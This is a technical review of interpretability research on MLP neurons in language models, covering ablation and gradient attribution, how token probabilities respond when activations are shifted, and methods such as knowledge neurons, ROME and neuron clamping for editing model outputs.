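Shilov and colleagues, who found the group that promotes vowel-initial words after "an", provide more direct evidence on early neurons. They used gradients to score the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, looked for neurons that repeatedly scored high together, and tested these groups on new prompts. In the two main tests, removing a group had to change the prediction substantially, and keeping it had to preserve the prediction when nearly all other MLP neurons in the same layers were removed.

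Several of the groups are entirely in early layers. The table shows three of them and, for contrast, one group near the end of the 32-layer model.

| Apparent function | Neurons | Layers | End of prompt | Top prediction | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect plural "-s" | 9 | 0–6 | "some NGOs" | "are" (13%) | "leaders" (53%) |
| Detect adverbs in "-ly" | 8 | 0–1 | "two independent normally" | "distributed" (100%) | "variables" (99%) |
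| Close parentheses | 32 | 0–8 | "class Solution(object" | "):" (96%) | ":" (92%) |
| Suppress "fraction" | 2 | 29 | "we could conceivably give" | "fractions" (21%) | "fractions" (74%) |

Without the eight neurons in layers 0 and 1, the model continues as if "normally" were "normal". Later layers are intact but work from the wrong grammatical information. A few early neurons can therefore determine a prediction by changing what later layers compute. This is consistent with the strong indirect effects that Finlayson and colleagues found at layer 0 of GPT-2.

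This doesn't make every early neuron important, or even every neuron in such a group. In the group for "an", removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect. The examples are also successes from a very large search. Groups of up to 128 neurons passed the tests in at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and in at least twelve layers on 3.3%. In a smaller comparison, the real groups passed on 9.9% of prompts, and groups with shuffled members passed on about 3%.

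The remaining 90% of prompts may depend on more spread-out computation or on groups of neurons that the search missed. Shilov and colleagues scored and removed neurons only at the last token of each prompt, so they couldn't find groups that work across several positions. They also left out the last two layers, where influence seemed to be spread over more neurons even on a single prompt.

Groups of neurons with different functions were concentrated at different depths. Neurons that complete split words were most common in layer 0, with a second peak around layers 15 to 17. Retrieval and arithmetic neurons peaked around layers 17 to 22, grammar neurons were more concentrated from layer 18 onward, and neurons that promote or suppress single tokens were mostly in the deepest layers tested. These are tendencies, since the table also includes some early grammar neurons.

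### How many neurons a token needs

Small groups of neurons can explain selected predictions, but this doesn't show how many neurons a model needs to keep its whole output distribution nearly unchanged on an ordinary token.

Tigges and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. The selected experts together have 4,096 neurons per layer. Keeping the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. If the loss was originally 2, the typical probability of the correct token fell by about 6%.

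Tigges and colleagues also found that neurons have most of their downstream influence when their activations are extreme, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A neuron that is unimportant on most tokens can therefore be important on a few.

The result supports a larger claim made in October 2026 by Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" in Qwen3-32B have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata notes that the figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. For example, a neuron that fires strongly on the Titanic fires weakly on sea voyages in general. If weak activations hardly affect the output, a description of a neuron can leave them out.

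*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a replication on 23 open models, reports less tidy results. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, and 17 of them were dense, meaning that they use all their neurons on every token. Within each of the four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it still needed about 20 times as many.

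| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also depends on which neurons one counts. Besides the experts that the router selects, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it untouched. They kept about 18% of the neurons active on a token if the shared expert's neurons are included. When inneratom-ai ranked the neurons from both kinds of expert together, keeping 12% was enough to stay within the same loss.

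The router may also make expert neurons look more specialised than they are. A neuron that receives only similar tokens will activate most strongly on similar tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router produced nearly the same selectivity. This check has not yet been run on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity.

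Both sides can be right about their own measure, because a prediction in a larger model involves a smaller share of the neurons but a larger number of them. The number matters more to anyone who has to inspect or set the neurons, and 286,000 is far too many to examine by hand. The counts are not minimums, because ranking neurons by activation keeps some that fire strongly but have little effect. A better ranking might need fewer. Limiting the rise in loss to a fixed percentage also gives large models a smaller absolute allowance, because their loss starts lower. This may raise their counts somewhat, but it seems unlikely to explain a twentyfold increase.

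Arora and colleagues found circuits of about 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement, which is consistent with the counts above. Those circuits only had to preserve one preference, with the other neurons set to their averages. Preserving the probabilities of all tokens with the other neurons set to zero is much harder.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) asks whether Goodfire's results would also hold on nonsense text, malicious prompts, or sequences whose pattern the model has to learn from the prompt. Such text could require many more neurons, and an average over ordinary text would not show this.

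### Sensitivity and contribution

Influence can look concentrated in a few neurons when researchers remove neurons, but spread across many when they shift activations slightly, because the two methods measure different quantities. If g is the gradient of a logit with respect to a neuron's activation a, shifting the activation by a small amount δ changes the logit by about δ·g, while setting it to zero changes the logit by about −a·g. Removing a neuron whose activation is near zero can therefore have almost no effect on the logit, even if the gradient is large.

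Suppose 1,000 neurons all have gradients of 0.1 or −0.1. Twenty of them have an activation of 5 and the rest have an activation of 0.02.

| | 20 strongly active neurons | 980 nearly inactive neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Change in logit when one neuron shifts by 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Change in logit when one neuron goes to zero | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Share of total sensitivity | 2% | 98% |
| Share of total ablation effect | 84% | 16% |

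All 1,000 neurons matter equally when measured by sensitivity, but 2% of them account for most of the effect when measured by ablation. Even the weak neurons' 16% share overstates the effect of removing them all together, because some of their contributions are positive and others negative, so they largely cancel. If the signs were random, the combined change would typically be about 0.06, little more than a tenth of the effect of one strong neuron.

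The gradient can be large even when a neuron's activation is zero, because the direct path from the neuron to a logit is linear. A closed gate keeps the activation near zero but doesn't change the direct path's contribution to the gradient.

Shilov and colleagues compared activation, gradient and the product of the two as ways of selecting neurons. In a test on about 850,000 prompts, groups found using the product explained 9.9% of the prompts. Groups found using gradients alone explained 6.3%. Those found using activations alone explained 2.7%, slightly less than shuffled groups did. A strong activation is therefore a poor sign of influence unless the output is also sensitive to the neuron.

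An inactive neuron with a large gradient doesn't help explain the current prediction, but increasing its activation may still change that prediction. Ablation can't identify such neurons, so intervention studies also measure how token probabilities respond to small changes in the activations of nearly inactive neurons.

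## How token probabilities respond when a neuron is shifted

Shifting a neuron's activation changes the logits, which softmax converts into probabilities. Softmax isn't linear, so the same logit change can have a large or tiny effect on a token's probability, depending on its starting value.

### From logits to probabilities

Suppose first that a shift changes only the target token's logit. If L is that logit and S is the sum of the exponentials of all the other logits, the target's probability is

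p = e^L/(e^L + S).

The slope of a token's probability p with respect to its logit L is p(1 − p). It peaks at 0.25 when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. Larger changes are easier to calculate using the odds, p/(1 − p), because adding δ to L multiplies the odds by e^δ.

| Probability before | Slope | Linear prediction for logit +1 | Actual, logit +1 | Actual, logit −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
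| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.027 | 0.004 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.973 |

A real neuron changes many logits at once. If one unit of activation changes the logit of each token j at the rate d_j, the slope of the target's probability p_t is

∂p_t/∂a = p_t(d_t − Σ p_j·d_j),

where the sum is the average rate over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. A neuron can therefore raise a token's logit and still make the token less likely. Suppose the target has a probability of 30%, a competitor has 60%, and the neuron raises the target's logit by 0.5 and the competitor's by 1. The target's probability falls to 22%.

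### A test of linearity

In *Neuron Empirical Gradient*, Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga (2024) measured this response directly. They took 1,000 factual prompts that a model answered correctly with a single token, shifted one neuron at a time by up to 10 in either direction, in steps of 0.2, and recorded the probability of the right answer at each step. Testing one neuron on one prompt takes about 100 runs, so they tested only a sample of neurons. They used three versions of BERT, an older model that fills in masked words, and three sizes of Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters).

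A neuron counted as linear if the correlation between the shift and the token's probability was at least 0.95 in absolute value for shifts within ±2. The test covered the 100 neurons with the largest gradients for each prompt, and between 91% and 98% of them passed in the six models. These neurons had lower correlations over wider ranges of shifts.

The threshold of 0.95 is lenient. For example, if a token has a probability of 1% and a neuron changes only that token's logit, by 0.5 per unit of activation, a shift of +2 raises the probability by 1.7 percentage points, while a shift of −2 lowers it by only 0.6. The correlation over the whole range is still about 0.97, so this neuron would pass. However, *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), an earlier report by the same team, used a threshold of 0.99. At least 89% of neurons still passed in every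 model, so most of the responses are close to straight lines over this range.

### How large the effects are

A response can be close to linear because it is tiny, and a correlation doesn't depend on the size of the effect. The 2024 report also summed the absolute gradients of the answer's probability across all neurons. The averages below are those sums divided by the number of neurons in each model.

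| Model | Sum of absolute gradients | Average per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 129.70 | about 0.0035 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.36 | about 0.000001 |
| Llama2-70B | 1.03 | less than 0.000001 |

At the average gradient, shifting a BERT-base neuron by 2 changes the answer's probability by 0.7 percentage points. The same shift in Llama2-7B changes it by about 0.0002 points. For a shift of 1 in every Llama2-7B neuron, each in the direction that raises the answer's probability, these gradients predict a total increase of only 36 points.

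Zhao and colleagues think individual neurons have more influence in BERT than in Llama 2 because the BERT models are smaller. Softmax may also contribute. The study used only prompts that the model answers correctly, and if Llama 2 is very confident on many of them, p(1 − p) is close to zero for those prompts, which shrinks every neuron's slope. Measuring the effect on logits instead of probabilities could separate the two explanations.

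Many of Llama 2's gradients are also close to the precision limit of the 16-bit numbers used to compute them, about 0.00000006. For randomly chosen Llama 2 neurons, the correlations were lower at small shifts than at large ones, whereas curvature would produce the opposite pattern. Rounding noise probably explains this, so these neurons provide poor evidence for or against linearity.

A shift of 2 is more realistic for some neurons than for others. BERT uses GELU, whose output never falls below about −0.17, so lowering a nearly inactive neuron by 2 gives it an activation that no text could produce. The test shows how the model responds to such values, which is useful to someone who plans to set them, but not how it processes ordinary text.

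### Which neurons and which layers

About half of the neurons raise the answer's probability when shifted upward, and about half lower it. The split was 50.2% to 49.8% in BERT-base and 46.0% to 45.9% in Llama2-7B. The remaining 8% in Llama2-7B had a gradient of exactly zero, probably because the true value was too small for the number format. Zhao and colleagues conclude that someone who wants to strengthen an answer should use each neuron's gradient to choose which way to shift it, instead of always raising activations.

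They also sorted the neurons by slope size and added up the slopes. The total kept rising until nearly all neurons were included, so no small group accounted for almost all of it. It rose more evenly in Llama 2 than in BERT. In BERT-base, more than 1,000 of the 36,864 neurons had slopes above 0.1, so the slopes were far from uniform. The slopes measure sensitivity, which can be widespread even when a few strongly active neurons contribute most of the current prediction.

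They propose from these results that a model's knowledge of a fact is a balance among many neurons, and that different activations could restore that balance. For example, raising both a neuron that promotes the answer and one that suppresses it could leave the probability unchanged. But almost any function that turns hundreds of thousands of numbers into one probability gives the same output for many different inputs, so this is weak evidence about where a model stores facts.

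The average size of the slopes grew with depth in BERT. In Llama 2 it peaked in the middle layers, fell, and rose again in the last few. Slopes also varied more between neurons in layers where their average size was larger. The correlation between average size and variation was 0.79 to 0.88 in BERT and 0.42 to 0.57 in Llama 2.

An appendix tests whether linear neurons occur throughout the model. It multiplies the share of layers that contain at least one linear neuron by a measure of evenness, which is 1 minus the ratio of the variance in counts across layers to the largest possible variance. This index was above 0.99 for BERT-base, BERT-large and Llama2-7B but only 0.63 for Llama2-70B. It can be high even when the counts differ greatly between layers, because the largest possible variance occurs when every linear neuron is in a single layer. In a 32-layer model, half of the layers could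 contain 19 times as many linear neurons as the other half, and the index would still be 0.97.

Softmax may also account for two findings from multiple-choice tests. On questions with "yes" or "no" as the answer, 97% of neurons had slopes of opposite sign for the two words, and the correlation between the slopes was −0.9996. If the two words share nearly all the probability, raising one must lower the other, whatever the neurons represent. Adding worked examples to the prompt made slopes 5.36 times larger on average, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the examples activating relevant neurons. The examples may instead have moved probability onto the permitted answers, where softmax is steeper.

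### NeurGrad and its sign

Zhao and colleagues call the slope of the fitted line the neuron empirical gradient. They fit it by linear regression through the origin, using the shifts within ±2 and the resulting changes in probability. To avoid the many runs this requires, they propose an estimate called NeurGrad:

estimated slope = −sign(A)·G,

where A is the neuron's original activation and G is the ordinary gradient of the answer's probability, computed by backpropagation. They compared it with the measured slopes of 100 randomly chosen neurons on each of 1,000 prompts. The table gives the correlations.

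| Model | Ordinary gradient | Integrated gradients | NeurGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | −0.891 | 0.717 | 0.996 |
| BERT-large | −0.931 | 0.736 | 1.000 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.012 | 0.673 | 0.977 |
| Llama2-13B | −0.011 | 0.696 | 0.964 |
| Llama2-70B | −0.039 | – | 0.781 |

NeurGrad is much faster than integrated gradients because it takes one backward pass instead of averaging over many. On Llama2-7B, NeurGrad took 1.04 times as long as the ordinary gradient and integrated gradients took 134 times as long, according to the team's Japanese-language paper, *ニューロン経験勾配によるモデル出力の制御と言語知識表現の統合* (2025). In that paper's version of the accuracy test, NeurGrad's correlation was 0.81 for Llama2-7B and 1.00 for Llama2-70B, nearly the reverse of the figures above. The correlation may vary so much because a few neurons with large slopes can dominate it.

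The first column of the table is puzzling. The gradient is by definition the slope for a small shift, so it should match the measured slope in both sign and size. But in BERT the two have opposite signs in almost every case, and in Llama 2 their signs seem unrelated.

The most likely explanation is that a positive shift in these experiments means moving the activation away from zero, although Zhao and colleagues don't define it that way. If a neuron has an activation of −2 and a gradient of 0.01, adding 1 moves the activation to −1 and raises the probability by 0.01. Shifting the activation away from zero by 1 instead moves it to −3 and lowers the probability by 0.01. So for a negative activation, the slope away from zero is the gradient with its sign reversed.

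This fits the correlations. BERT-base has an average activation of −0.04 and a minimum of −0.17, so most of its activations are probably slightly negative, and most signs would be reversed. In Llama2-7B the average is zero, so about half would be reversed and the correlation would be near zero. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiply the average gradient by the activation, which reverses the sign in the same cases. Their correlations with the measured slopes are positive.

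But the slope away from zero would be sign(A)·G, without the minus sign. The published formula gives the slope towards zero. If most activations in BERT are negative, that slope should agree with the ordinary gradient instead of opposing it. The minus sign may be a mistake, or it may come from a detail of the code.

The ordinary gradient, with its own sign, is the right one to use for setting a neuron to a particular value, as in attribution patching. Reading NeurGrad's published formula as the effect of raising the activation gives the wrong direction for every neuron with a positive activation. Ignoring negative values doesn't avoid the problem, because *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* found that models with GELU or SiLU actively use them. The gradients match the measured slopes well in size however the sign is resolved.

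If shifts do move activations away from zero, the even split between neurons that raise and lower the answer's probability would instead show that, to first order, about as many neurons currently support the right answer as oppose it.

### A neuron that helps only within a narrow band

*Do we need sparsity afterall?*, an exploratory forum post based on about 20 hours of work, describes a neuron in Gemma-2-2B with a clearly nonlinear effect. The prompt was "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model's top prediction was "Austin", at 33.5% probability, followed by "the". Neuron 3428 in layer 18 had a strongly negative activation at the last token.

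Adding between 0.25 and 2 to this activation slightly increased the logit of "Austin" relative to that of "the". Ablation and large additions or subtractions sharply reduced the difference. The neuron's effects were about 0.1 to 0.15 logits. If a 0.15 increase came entirely from the logit of "Austin", the word's probability would rise from 33.5% to about 36.9%.

Softmax can't produce this pattern, because the experiment measured a difference between two logits. The final normalisation can. Suppose that the final stream has a length of 10 and gives one token a lead of 40 over another before normalisation. Each unit of the neuron's activation adds 0.8 to that lead, along with a vector of length 1 at a right angle to the stream. If the normalisation divides by the stream's length, a shift of δ gives a lead of

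(40 + 0.8δ)/√(100 + δ²).

| Shift | −10 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in logits | 2.26 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.08 | 3.94 | 3.39 |

A small positive shift raises the token's probability a little, and a large shift in either direction lowers it because it makes the residual stream vector longer. Gemma-2 also normalises each MLP layer's output before adding it to the stream, so a very large activation in one neuron shrinks the contributions of all the others in its layer. Later layers probably contribute as well, and the post doesn't separate these causes.

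The effect also depended on which token "Austin" was compared with. Ablating the neuron reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by 0.13 to 0.14 logits but increased its lead over "Sacramento". This example shows that a slope measured near the original activation can give the wrong sign for the effect of a large shift. It covers only one family of prompts and one neuron, chosen for its very negative activation, so it doesn't show how common such narrow bands are.

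### Large and joint shifts

In the same study, the author made a larger intervention by copying layer 19 activations at several token positions from a matching prompt about San Francisco. This raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7 and its probability from 0.07% to 15.4%, while the logit of "Austin" barely changed. Neuron 270 accounted for 70% to 80% of the predicted effect.

The gradient predicted that Sacramento's logit would gain 7.70 on Austin's, about 35% more than the actual 5.71. A linear prediction of the probability would have been much further off. At a probability of 0.07%, the slope with respect to the logit is about 0.0007, so a linear estimate for a logit increase of 5.7 gives only about 0.5%. Multiplying the odds by e^5.7 gives about 17%, close to the measured value. For large shifts, it is therefore better to estimate the change in the logits first and then convert it to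 a probability.

The same problem arises when many small shifts add up. Suppose a token has a probability of 1%, and 100 neurons each raise its logit by 0.05. Each neuron alone raises the probability by about 0.05 percentage points, and the response is almost perfectly linear. Adding these 100 increases to the original 1% predicts a probability of about 6%. But if the changes in the logit simply add, the logit rises by 5, and the actual probability is 60%.

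Zhao and colleagues changed the activations of up to 4,096 neurons together and compared the sum of NeurGrad's estimates with the measured change in probability. The correlation weakened with more neurons and larger shifts, but in the main test it was still at least 0.7 with 4,096 neurons. In further tests with shifts of up to 2, it stayed above 0.8 in BERT-base, while for Llama2-7B they report only that it stayed above 0.5. A correlation of 0.7 means that the estimates account for about half of the variation in the measured changes, and 0.5 means a quarter. Even with a high correlation, the estimated changes could be consistently too large or too small.

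The Gemma-2-2B experiments showed a similar limit in logits, so softmax can't be the only cause. Predictions were accurate for small groups of neurons but too high for larger ones. Changing as few as five neurons in layers 18 to 25 was enough to give "Sacramento" a higher logit than "Austin". Moving the chosen neurons from their original activations towards their values on the San Francisco prompt increased the effect, but pushing them beyond those values didn't increase it further and sometimes reduced it slightly.

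## Editing outputs by setting neuron activations

Since at least 2021, researchers have changed language models' answers by setting the activations of a few MLP neurons. Methods for choosing the neurons have improved, but changing one neuron can still affect many other outputs.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, gave BERT-base sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and looked for the neurons that contributed most to each answer. They scored each neuron at the position of the blank by its effect on the probability of the right answer, using integrated gradients with 20 steps from an activation of zero to the original activation. For each sentence, they kept the neurons whose score was more than a fifth of the highest.

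Some of these neurons might respond to the wording of the sentence rather than to the fact. Dai and colleagues therefore phrased each fact in about nine ways and kept only the neurons that recurred in most versions. They called the remaining neurons knowledge neurons and found an average of 4.13 per fact, out of 36,864 in the model.

The search took only 13.3 seconds per fact. Giving each neuron its own path would have required about 6.6 million gradients for nine sentences, so the search presumably moved many neurons along their paths together. If so, the scores also reflect interactions between neurons.

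Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29.03%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. These changes are relative, so a probability of 40% would fall to about 28% or rise to about 52%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the neurons with the highest activations, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.47%, and doubling their activations also lowered it, by 1.27%.

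### Objections to knowledge neurons

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for the plural words "these" and "those" and another for the singular "this" and "that". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less likely, including some that weren't part of the search, such as "both" and "several". But editing such neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2% of sentences.

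Edits based on knowledge neurons also did poorly at replacing facts. Niu and colleagues cite an evaluation by other researchers in which these edits produced the intended new answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

These results are compatible with the large changes in probability that Dai and colleagues measured. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 60% and the runner-up 10%. If the right answer's probability falls by 29%, to about 43%, and the other tokens keep their proportions, the runner-up rises only to about 14%, so the model still gives the same answer. Dai and colleagues had presented their experiments as a proof of concept and noted that some facts might require changing more neurons.

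Niu and colleagues also object to calling what MLP neurons store "knowledge". Setting the plural neuron to zero made "scattered" less likely. That word is more common before plurals, but "scattered rioting" is also grammatical. They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of which tokens tend to occur together.

They reached the same view after testing ROME (rank-one model editing), a method that changes MLP weights. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, the model still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. Whether we call such patterns knowledge matters little to someone who only wants to change a token's probability, but the results suggest that an edit will affect other words from similar contexts and may fail when the question is phrased differently.

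*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) compared the results of causal tracing, a form of patching that restores parts of a corrupted run, with the success of ROME edits. It found that the location tracing identified for a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would work best.

One possible reason is that tracing finds the places that carry the information in an ordinary run, whereas an edit only needs a place from which a new signal can reach the output and outweigh the old one. A later layer may therefore be suitable for editing even if an earlier layer retrieved the fact.

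Niu and colleagues agree that causal tracing results don't match well with where edits succeed, but they reject the broader suggestion that understanding a model's mechanisms may not help people change its behaviour. They attribute the mismatch to the restriction to MLPs and argue that a fuller account, including attention, would lead to better edits. The objection also applies less directly to rankings that estimate the effect of the planned change. A gradient with respect to a neuron's activation estimates what a small change to that activation will do, while causal tracing measures the effect of undoing damage to the prompt.

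### Choosing the neurons and the change

The first step is to define the target, preferably as a difference between two logits. To make a model answer "Texas" instead of "Austin", one would measure the logit of "Texas" minus that of "Austin". The probability of "Texas" alone can stay close to zero even when an edit is making progress.

The next step is to rank the neurons by their effect on that difference. Direct logit attribution is enough in the last layers, but earlier neurons need a gradient-based score. The experimenter should use the gradient times the activation to find neurons to turn down, and the gradient alone to find neurons to turn up, since inactive neurons are then also candidates. Both scores are estimates, so the experimenter should test the top candidates by changing their activations and running the model.

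There are several ways to change a neuron with activation a and output vector w_out.

| Change | New activation | Vector added to the stream | Effect if the neuron was inactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | −a·w_out | None |
| Scale by k | k·a | (k − 1)·a·w_out | None |
| Shift by δ | a + δ | δ·w_out | Same as if active |
| Clamp to c | c | (c − a)·w_out | Adds c·w_out |

Scaling a neuron's activation strengthens or weakens its effect where it is already active and does nothing elsewhere, so the effect still depends on context. Clamping the activation to a fixed value makes the neuron contribute the same vector on every input. The sign also matters in a gated model, where activations can be negative. Doubling an activation of −5.7 gives −11.4, which subtracts more of the output vector. Clamping the same neuron to a positive value would reverse its effect.

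For a late neuron, a rough calculation gives the size of the change. In an earlier example, a neuron's output vector had dot products of 5 and 1 with two tokens' unembedding vectors, and the normalisation scale was 20, so each unit of activation shifts the difference between the two logits by 0.2. Closing a gap of 2 logits would require raising the activation by 10, from 6 to 16. If the neuron rarely exceeds 8 in ordinary text, raising five such neurons by 2 units each would be safer.

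The last step is to test the edit. Niu and colleagues describe three standard tests: whether the edit changes the answer, whether the change carries over to other phrasings, and whether unrelated answers stay the same. A harder test is whether the model uses the new fact elsewhere. If an edit changes someone's university from Dublin to Harvard, for example, the model should also say that the person studied in Boston. In the work they cite, editing methods succeeded about 90% of the time on rephrased questions but only about 50% on questions of this kind. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons by similar amounts is a useful control.

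### Late and early neurons

The effects of late neurons are easier to predict. Few layers come after them, so shifting a late neuron's activation changes a token's logit by about as much as direct logit attribution predicts, in any context. Raising the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large should therefore promote " an" regardless of the text's subject, but it will change the top prediction only where the logit for " an" was already close to the highest. The experimenter also has to make the change at the position that predicts the next token and, in generated text, repeat it for every token it should affect.

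Early neurons can change more of the output, but the result depends on the text. When Shilov and colleagues removed the eight early neurons that detect adverbs ending in "-ly", Llama-3.1-8B predicted "variables". Later layers selected that word, so the neurons didn't need a direct connection to it. In another sentence, the same change would have favoured a different word.

Editing a late neuron is better suited to promoting or suppressing a particular token, while editing an early neuron is better suited to changing how the model processes a word. The early edit has to be made at that word's position.

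### The "say a capital" neuron

Neuron 8079 in layer 23 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is between these extremes, with eight attention layers and eight MLP layers after it. It had the highest score in the "say a capital" group of the "Texas" circuit. To test it more widely, Arora and colleagues wrote 50 questions about state capitals in the style of the one about Dallas. They multiplied the neuron's activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city mentioned in the question.

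Changing this one neuron's activation switched the top answer from the capital to the state for most of the questions. The switch presumably came at the low end of the range, where the neuron no longer promotes a capital. The result is a real test of the ranking because the later layers, attention weights and normalisation could all respond to the change. The score used to select the neuron had treated the attention weights and normalisation as constant.

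The neuron adds the same vector each time, so it can't by itself distinguish Austin from Sacramento. It may promote capitals in general, or it may strengthen later neurons that promote a particular capital, such as the "say Austin" neurons in layers 30 and 31. The experiment measured the total effect, so it doesn't distinguish between these routes.

The state was also an easy answer to switch to. The model has to identify Texas to answer "Austin", so "Texas" probably already ranks high among its possible outputs. Making the model give an unrelated answer would require a larger change or changing more neurons.

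### Clamping a neuron to force an output

In *Decoding specialised feature neurons in LLMs with the final projection layer*, Davies (2025) searched Llama 3.1 8B for neurons associated with single concepts, such as "dog" and "California", by applying the unembedding to the up projection weights. This takes less than 15 minutes for the whole model. With the "dog" neuron clamped, the instruct version always discussed dogs when asked about its favourite animal.

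That question is an easy test because dogs are a common answer anyway. The method also uses the neuron's input vector w_up, so it describes what the neuron detects. It correctly describes what the neuron promotes only when w_up and w_out are aligned, as in enrichment neurons. If the clamp applied only to the up projection's output, as the method's focus suggests, the gate would still determine how much of the clamped value reached the residual stream.

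More than 75% of the neurons had the same top token in the base and instruct models, so a label from one version would usually apply to the other.

In *WASD*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest set of units sufficient to keep an output unchanged when the prompt varies. They call these units neurons, but the units come from Circuit Tracer, an Anthropic method that replaces parts of a model with trained approximations, so the results may not carry over to the model's own MLP neurons.

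In tests on Gemma-2-2B, the researchers made small edits to each prompt and recorded each unit's highest activation across the edited versions. They multiplied this activation by 6.5 to get the value at which to clamp the unit. Starting with the unit that contributed most to the output, they added clamps one at a time, keeping each only if it increased the share of edited prompts that preserved the original output. They stopped when this share reached 90%, then removed any unnecessary clamps.

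| Units clamped | Output preserved, sentiment task | Output preserved, factual task |
|---|---|---|
| Three with the highest contribution | 46.37% | 48.04% |
| Ten with the highest contribution | 30.95% | 50.33% |
| Set found by the WASD search | 91.92% | 92.60% |

On the sentiment task, the WASD sets averaged only 1.53 units, while clamping the ten units with the highest contributions did worse than clamping three. Attribution scores are thus a poor way to choose units for large, simultaneous changes.

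Success rates of just over 90% are about what one would expect from a search that stops at 90%. The size of the clamps is a bigger concern. Yu and colleagues warn that too high a factor reduces the method to finding a single neuron's preferred output. This may already be happening, since the clamps are 6.5 times the highest recorded activation and one or two units are enough. The search also doesn't show that the chosen units produce the output in an ordinary run, since a strong enough push from elsewhere in the model could produce it too.

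### Facts that take many neurons to break

Shone and Dunlap found that a model usually still recalls a fact correctly unless many of its neurons change, although the "say a capital" result might suggest that one neuron can remove a fact. Those neurons mostly represent ideas related to the fact, and they contribute through several paths.

Both results can be correct because they concern different changes. When the model answers "Texas" instead of "Austin", it gives a different kind of answer but may still have all the information that links Texas to Austin. To get the fact wrong, it has to give another city a higher logit than Austin. Suppose Austin's logit is 3.5 higher than that of any other city, and five neurons each contribute 1 to that lead. Removing any three of them leaves the answer unchanged, even if no later layer compensates.

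Shone and Dunlap also tested whether neurons could steer a model's general behaviour. They chose neurons by the text that activates them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readouts, then used the neurons' output vectors as steering vectors. This worked about as well as trained methods, which need labelled examples or a separately trained dictionary of features.

Adding a neuron's output vector has the same effect within the layer as shifting the neuron's activation. This works even when the neuron is inactive, so it can push the model in a direction that the neuron normally supplies only in particular contexts. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the neuron causes the behaviour in ordinary runs.

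### Why edits have side effects

Many side effects occur because the model uses the same neuron for several outputs. Dai and colleagues found that two facts of the same type, such as two capitals, shared an average of 1.23 of their roughly four knowledge neurons, while facts of different types shared almost none. Editing one capital is therefore likely to affect others. Similarly, the same neuron promotes "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel author, so turning it down to correct one answer would weaken the other.

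If later layers compensate for part of a change, the experimenter needs a larger change to get the same result, and the larger change also has a greater effect on everything else.

A large change also affects the model through normalisation. The *Neuron Persona Library* is an extreme example. For each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B, it added the neuron's output vector to the residual stream, with a positive or negative sign, and asked the model "Who are you?" It scaled the vector to 1.25 times the typical length of the stream at that layer, and tried again with factors of 1, 0.75 and 0.5 if the reply was incoherent.

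Adding a vector at a right angle to the stream, with 1.25 times the stream's length, makes the stream about 1.6 times as long. Normalisation then reduces everything else in the stream to 62% of its previous strength, whatever the added vector represents. A vector with half the stream's length still reduces it to 89%.

In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Raising the activation of neuron 271 in layer 7, for instance, made it say it was a smallpox virus. This doesn't show that the neuron represents smallpox or controls the model's identity, because the library covers only one prompt, a language model labelled the replies, and random vectors of the same length would probably produce some strange replies too.

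The strongly pushed model was also unstable. About a third of its replies changed when the same prompts were grouped into different batches, which affects only tiny rounding errors. The model always chose the most probable token, so these errors could change a reply only when two tokens were almost tied for most probable. The strong pushes may have made near-ties more common. The clearest personas were more stable, and 536 of 580 reappeared in three different groupings.

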